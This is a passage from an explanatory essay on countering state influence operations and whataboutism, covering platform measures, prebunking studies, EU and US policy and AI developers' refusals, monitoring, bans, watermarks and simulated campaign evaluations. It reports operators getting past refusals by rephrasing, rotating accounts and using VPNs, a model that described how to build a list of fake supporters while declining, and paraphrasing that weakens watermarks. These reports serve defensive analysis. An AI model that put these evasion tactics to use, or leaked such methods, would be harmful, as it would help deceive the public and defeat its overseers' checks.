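Removal may help even when a network persists. Google said that most of the network's YouTube channels in 2022 had no subscribers when it removed them, and that more than 80% of the videos had fewer than 100 views. The channels might have found an audience if Google had left them alone, or they might have been too dull to attract one. Nobody can test this by leaving a random half of a covert network online. Platforms also have to remove content quickly to defend against flooding.

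Removal systems can also hurt the people they should protect, as the alleged campaign of complaints against Hui Bo suggests. A platform that acts on the number of complaints favors whoever controls the most accounts. Counting only complaints from established, unconnected accounts would help. The methods for finding coordinated posts could also find coordinated complaints, but only the platforms have the data to do that.

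### Slowing down new accounts

A platform can also keep new accounts' posts out of hashtags and search results for a while without deleting anything. This looks well suited to countering flooding, since Warren and colleagues report that Spamouflage often flooded with accounts created from scratch. In one case, the network filled #accelerationism, a tag that critics used to mock Xi Jinping, with posts about video games and car racing.

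No published trial seems to have measured the effect of such limits, but Linvill and colleagues' counts for #Xinjiang give some idea. Even if every tweet that was an account's first action was fake, hiding those tweets would have removed fewer than a fifth as many tweets as came from accounts Twitter later suspended. A delay of several weeks would catch more, but it would also hide tweets from genuine newcomers, and operators could get around it by buying older accounts.

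### Saying who is speaking, and from where

Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross found in 2020 that labeling a foreign state channel on YouTube could reduce the effect of its election misinformation, but only when viewers noticed the label. In April 2023, Twitter removed its labels from state media. NewsGuard found that engagement with a group of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state accounts rose by 70% over the next 90 days. Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely it recommended such accounts, which is probably a bigger reason for the increase than the missing labels.

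Labels are probably less effective against a true comparison than against a false claim, because the Americans in Chow and Levin's experiments responded mostly to the comparison, not to who made it.

X went further in November 2025, when it began showing where accounts appeared to be based. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that accounts posted less after the change if their claimed location didn't match the one X displayed. The decline was concentrated among accounts in Asia and Africa. The posts they did publish received about as much engagement as before, so the change apparently deterred the accounts' owners rather than their readers. The study doesn't show how many of these owners worked for governments rather than, for example, earning money from American political arguments. Users can also display a region instead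 of a country.

China's experience suggests that displaying users' locations can discourage criticism across provinces without reducing participation from abroad. On 28 April 2022, Weibo began showing the location of everyone who posted or commented, according to SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Officials said this would counter misinformation and foreign interference. But *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) found no fall in participation from abroad. It found that people commented less on local issues in other provinces, and that critical comments fell especially sharply. The researchers attribute this to more replies insulting commenters for where they came from.

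The location display made a new kind of deflection easy. Someone who complained about another province's officials could now expect a reply about their own province rather than about the complaint. The same could happen on X to an exile who criticises a government from abroad. Showing the country could also endanger a critic who still lives under that government.

### Notes written by users

On X, users can propose a note that adds context to a post, and the note appears publicly if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that posts received 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared than they would have otherwise. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only 12%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the reposting would have happened before the note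 appeared.

Nobody seems to have tested notes on deflecting posts. Notes could suit a misleading comparison because they don't have to call the post false. A note under the Morales comparison, for example, could say that his own pilots had asked to land in Vienna. But a note would do little against a strong comparison, and people who normally disagree would probably also disagree about whether it was fair. Notes are almost useless against a flood of holiday photographs because no single photograph needs correcting.

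### Teaching people to recognise the move

Platforms can also teach people about manipulation before they encounter it, which psychologists call inoculation or prebunking. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues developed five short videos and tested them in experiments and on YouTube (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). The videos covered techniques such as scapegoating and personal attacks, but not whataboutism.

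*Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) filled that gap with a one-minute cartoon. In it, a doctor is on trial for selling grapefruit juice as a cure for a broken arm. He protests that a colleague sells apple juice for broken legs, but the judge finds him guilty anyway. The video then gives political examples, including leaders who answer charges of human rights violations by pointing to another country.

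The researchers showed 1,603 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, either this video, one about another fallacy or one about freezer burn. Participants then rated how manipulative they found a series of invented social media posts. Those who had seen the whataboutism video rated whataboutist posts as more manipulative than the freezer-burn group did, but the difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the whataboutism video would give the higher rating about 56% of the time.

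The video didn't make people more suspicious of similar posts without the fallacy. But its effect on discernment, the gap between ratings of fallacious and fair posts, was statistically significant only in an exploratory analysis, not in the main one. It also had no clear effect on people's willingness to share the posts.

The video about straw men worked better against whataboutism than the video about whataboutism did. It raised ratings of whataboutist posts by 0.46 standard deviations and clearly improved discernment. It may have done better because it made people think about whether a reply addressed what the other person had said, which is a good question to ask about any deflection. The whataboutism video taught the narrower lesson that someone else's guilt is no defence, which is true but doesn't help people judge when a comparison is good evidence that the critic is insincere.

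Learning to recognise a manipulation technique does not always help people judge whether a claim is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. It also cites five studies of emotional manipulation in which people got better at spotting the technique, but got better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

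*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested broader training on 749 Americans. Some participants received training that covered 13 groups of persuasion strategies and reminded them that using persuasion doesn't make a claim false. On average, the training didn't significantly improve discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false claims. It did widen that gap by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for claims on unfamiliar topics, and it left belief in true claims unchanged.

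The reminder may matter for whataboutism too. Guo and colleagues gave the same lessons to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rated true claims as less believable when the lessons left out the reminder, but became better at separating true claims from false ones when they included it. A lesson on whataboutism could also warn that some comparisons are fair, but nobody seems to have tested this.

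The lessons may also fade. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) argues that one session of inoculation is not enough. Biddlestone and colleagues measured their video's effect immediately, so nobody knows whether viewers would still recognise whataboutism a month later. Still, the video costs little to show, and if it fails, it doesn't silence anyone, as a removal rule can.

### What the platforms do now

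Meta, X, TikTok and YouTube all ban deceptive accounts or coordinated manipulation, but none bans whataboutism. They differ more in how they handle state media and context.

| Platform | State media | Context from users |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Labels state-controlled outlets, and banned RT worldwide in 2024 | Notes replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 |
| X | Dropped its labels in 2023 | Notes, plus account locations since November 2025 |
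| TikTok | Labels outlets, and since 2024 has restricted recommendations of those that target foreign audiences on current affairs | Launched notes in the United States in 2025 |
| YouTube | Labels government-funded channels, and has blocked Russian state-funded ones worldwide since 2022 | Began testing notes in the United States in 2024 |

Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, have also published regular reports on the covert networks they remove. TikTok's reports count accounts from old networks that were trying to return. If every company published this kind of figure in the same form, it would show how long a removal lasts.

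### What the law requires

European law mostly targets conduct. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. It doesn't prohibit deflection or make lawful propaganda illegal. The European Commission can fine a company that violates the Act up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The main exception is the EU's sanctions, which since March 2022 have banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik, whatever a particular broadcast contains.

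The Act also offers some protection against malicious complaints. Platforms must explain why they have restricted a post or account and let the user appeal, and they can't leave the appeal entirely to software. They must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. That rule would be less effective against false complaints spread across many fake accounts, because each account might file only one.

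Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks. This data could help answer questions that outsiders can't, such as how many people searched for a hashtag while it was full of spam. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### What the United States has cut

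The United States, by contrast, cut back its work against foreign influence and misinformation in 2025. In February, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the government's cybersecurity agency put on leave staff who worked on election disinformation. In April, the State Department closed the office that had taken over its work against foreign propaganda, and the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation. In August, the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts that included the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

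Officials defended several of these cuts by arguing that the government had used the fight against disinformation to censor Americans. It is dangerous for a state to tell platforms which opinions to remove, which is another reason to prefer rules about conduct. But the cuts also affected work that didn't involve judging opinions. In 2020, for example, after a tip from the FBI, Facebook and Twitter removed accounts linked to Peace Data, a fake news site run by people connected to the Internet Research Agency. The site had hired real freelance journalists, so its articles alone would not have exposed the operation.

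## What can model developers do, and where does their reach end?

Developers can refuse requests, investigate suspicious accounts, ban the people behind them, and share their findings with platforms and governments. Refusals work well in tests, and investigations have exposed whole campaigns. There is little evidence so far that bans or shared findings reduce the amount of deflection that reaches readers. Developers also cannot control models that operators run on their own computers, and those models are good enough to write short posts.

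### Rules against hidden campaigns

OpenAI restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company bans users who run influence operations. Such rules depend on who is asking and why, so they don't forbid whataboutism itself. They allow a student to ask for a list of American interventions in foreign elections but forbid an operator to request one for a network of fake voters, even though the two requests could be identical.

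Anthropic also blocks access from Iran. Employees of Iranian propaganda institutions got in anyway, using VPNs and foreign phone numbers.

### How well refusals hold

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with 300 election-related requests that break its rules and 300 that don't. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model handled 99.67% of the forbidden requests safely and refused none of the legitimate ones.

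Longer conversations are harder. When simulated users pressed over several turns, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 90% of the time (±5 points). In earlier simulations of influence operations, Anthropic reported 94% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic introduced a new set of test conversations starting with Claude Opus 5, so these figures don't show whether models are getting better or worse. In one conversation, a user repeatedly rephrased a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but in doing so it described how to put such a list together.

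A model that avoids bad answers 90% of the time may still give one to an operator who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting a bad answer, ten attempts would produce at least one about 65% of the time. They would also give investigators more to notice.

Real operators do persist after refusals. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources. A user building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one document as material for political defamation. In both cases, the refusals blocked some of the worst requests but didn't end the project. ChatGPT also refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi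 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026), but the campaign went ahead anyway.

However, these are all operations that someone caught. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would leave almost nothing to report, so refusals may deter more people than the published cases suggest.

### Why one comment looks innocent

Developers' reach is limited mainly because most deflection doesn't require a forbidden request. Asking for a complaint about American beef breaks no rule, and developers want their models to help with political writing. Mythos 5.1 refused only 2.1% of the prompts in Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which includes requests to argue for a position. Anthropic counts a low refusal rate as a good result. If a model refused to criticise governments, most of the people affected would be those with genuine complaints.

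The same goes for research. Anthropic found operators using Claude for "counter-dossiers" on UN special rapporteurs, the independent experts who investigate human rights abuses. A dossier like that could help a government attack a critic instead of answering the criticism, but a journalist preparing for an interview might ask for much the same facts.

OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging exchanges one at a time. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for a short political complaint works for an influence operation, and some sign, such as asking for the same complaint in several voices, is ten times as common among operators as among other users. After one sign, the odds are still about 1,000 to one that the user is innocent. After four independent signs of that strength, the odds are about even, which justifies an investigation but not a ban.

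Some signs of an influence operation are quite mechanical. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Each time, a custom program requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Another operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites. Its prompts all specified the same output format, exact character limits, and three or four internal links per article. Any one of its requests to rewrite an article could have come from an ordinary publisher.

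Looking for patterns means analysing a great many private conversations. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to do this with less human reading in *Clio* (2024):

1. A model summarises what each conversation is about, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model names and describes each group, and the system drops groups that are too small.
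4. Analysts browse the groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones, without reading the conversations.

In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Detecting a flood is a similar problem. But Clio's minimum group size, which protects privacy, could hide a lone operator with one account, like the user who planned the Takaichi campaign. Anthropic has also described summarising individual interactions and then summarising the summaries, which is better suited to following one user over time.

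### Bans and tips

When an investigation confirms an operation, Anthropic bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve detection, and shares identifying details with other companies and, where appropriate, the authorities. OpenAI does much the same, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scammers and hackers. That count doesn't measure how much propaganda the bans prevented.

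Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network early, before it could build a real audience. That seems generous, since most of the network's fake accounts dated from June and July 2025 and the bans described in Anthropic's report began in December. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified got little visible response. Most content from the other operations also did poorly, so the articles themselves may explain the small audience better than the ban does.

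Bans matter even less to operators who own a broadcaster, because their staff can go back to writing the material by hand and still air it. The operations with the widest genuine reach in Anthropic's report worked through state media, including radio and global television. One Russian state media employee used Claude for captions, scripts and headlines, and at least some of this material went on air.

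Banned operators also come back. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes the Russian operation Stop News as a repeat offender. OpenAI also linked a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. It made the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed account.

That is some of the best evidence for sharing leads. Outside tips also help. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian activity abroad and independently confirmed who was involved. In the French case, Anthropic published an identifier that tied all the sites to one account, so other companies could check for it.

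Developers seldom report how many accounts a platform removed because of their tips, or how quickly it acted. In the United States, the 2025 cuts left fewer officials for developers to notify.

### Could a model run the campaign itself?

Anthropic also tests what its models could do for an operator if they didn't refuse. It gives a version of each model, trained without much of the safety training, access to a simulated set of social networks. The model can create or acquire accounts, post, and track the results over several weeks, while the simulation imposes bans and rate limits. In one scenario the campaign aims to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it aims to inflame social divisions. The table shows the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

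| Model with reduced safety training | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic's framework has two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work in a campaign that would normally need several skilled groups. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

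Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with the second threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between strong models. Other copies of Claude also played the social media users, and they may be easier or harder to fool than people. The fully trained model refused both tasks.

The scores still deserve attention because the test covers finding accounts, keeping them active and adapting to bans, which are the resource-intensive parts of flooding. It doesn't cover deflection directly, since neither scenario asks the model to draw attention away from a criticism. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists influence campaigns among the subjects of its system card too.

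### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

OpenAI has moved away from this kind of test. An early version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would rely instead on the Model Spec (its guidelines for model behavior), its limits on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

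Some critics objected. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue or folding it into its existing usage rules.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject to meet Californian and EU rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations, among four systemic risks. The framework defines three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for this one, and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release usually suits these risks better than testing models beforehand. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities tracked by its own safety framework in September 2025.

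OpenAI has a good point about ordinary deflection, since no test of a model's abilities can show why someone wants a particular complaint. But a developer can't learn from monitoring after release that its next model will be able to manage a thousand accounts alone. It might learn this from a simulated campaign, so a developer that drops either monitoring or simulation will miss something.

### Watermarks on short posts

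A watermark could help platforms recognise a model's text after it leaves the developer's service. In a well-known design, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret rule splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each token (a word or part of one), and the model favours green. Someone who knows the rule counts the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the score is

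*z* = (2*G* − *T*) / √*T*.

Ordinary text scores about zero on average, and about one text in 30,000 would score above 4 by chance. The table assumes that the watermark makes 75% of tokens green and that 30 words are about 40 tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-word comment | 13 | 1.8 |
| A 30-word post | 40 | 3.2 |
| A 200-word message | 267 | 8.2 |
| Fifty ten-word comments together | 650 | 12.7 |

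Ten words are too few to detect a watermark reliably. All 13 tokens would be green by chance in one human comment out of 8,192, so a platform that required all 13 would still wrongly flag about 120 of every million human comments it checked. Pooling comments solves this, provided they don't keep repeating the same phrases. But the platform must first suspect that the comments belong together, so on short text a watermark is better for confirming a network than for finding one.

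Editing weakens a watermark. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people paraphrased a watermarked text, detecting the watermark took about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. That is roughly the length of 60 ten-word comments.

Watermarks are at least practical. Google DeepMind tried its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful change in how users rated them. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built an accurate text watermark but was still deciding whether to release it, partly because bad actors could get around it and it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These examples don't show that a watermark has disrupted an influence operation.

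Provenance records, which are signed statements of origin attached to a file, are even less useful here. They can travel with a propaganda cartoon if platforms preserve them, but a comment pasted into a box has no file to attach them to. Either method can show at most that a machine wrote something, and plenty of honest people use the same machines. An operator who runs a private model can also leave out the mark.

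### Do refusals only move the work elsewhere?

Sceptics of refusals argue that operators can use another model. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that operators may already use different models at different stages of their work. The user behind the Takaichi campaign claimed that Chinese teams had tried open-weight models. The Bangladeshi operator probably took the image prompts to another company's model, since Claude doesn't generate images.

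Musser's cost model implies a limit on what monitoring can achieve, because an operator will accept extra costs on a monitored model only until the next-best alternative becomes cheaper. In the earlier example, where three quarters of the model's posts are usable, a reviewer who checks 100 posts an hour costs about 13 cents per usable post. If only half of an open-weight model's posts are usable, the figure rises to 20 cents. Refusals and bans can then add at most about 7 cents a post, or about $93 for 1,400 posts, before the operator switches. If nobody reviews the posts, or the open model is just as good, refusals and bans add almost nothing. Musser concluded that monitoring does little to raise costs once good open alternatives exist.

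A weaker model seems good enough for bulk comments, but operators use models for much more than that. According to Anthropic, operators had Claude build dashboards to manage about a thousand fake accounts, sort voters by constituency, write employment contracts that demanded political loyalty, and plan campaigns that would otherwise have required an office full of staff. A weaker model is a bigger handicap for that kind of work. Operators who could have downloaded a free model instead disguised their location and rotated dozens of accounts to use commercial ones, which suggests that the difference matters to them. They may just have found the commercial products more convenient, but even then, losing access would make their work harder.

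The other reply is that monitoring helps developers identify operators. The Iranian users repeatedly named their institutions and roles while talking to Claude, and some of their documents carried official branding. The status reports that a Chinese user pasted into ChatGPT described a programme that outsiders had seen only in part. If those users had worked on private models from the start, the public would know much less about either effort. This benefit could shrink as operators read the published reports and become more careful. Anthropic already lists better concealment among the trends it sees.

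Refusing requests can also make a campaign harder to expose. If a model refuses an operator's first request, the operator may move the whole campaign somewhere nobody is watching, but a developer that waits to learn more may be helping the campaign in the meantime. The Takaichi case is mildly reassuring because the user whom ChatGPT had refused came back about two weeks later with the status report that revealed the campaign.
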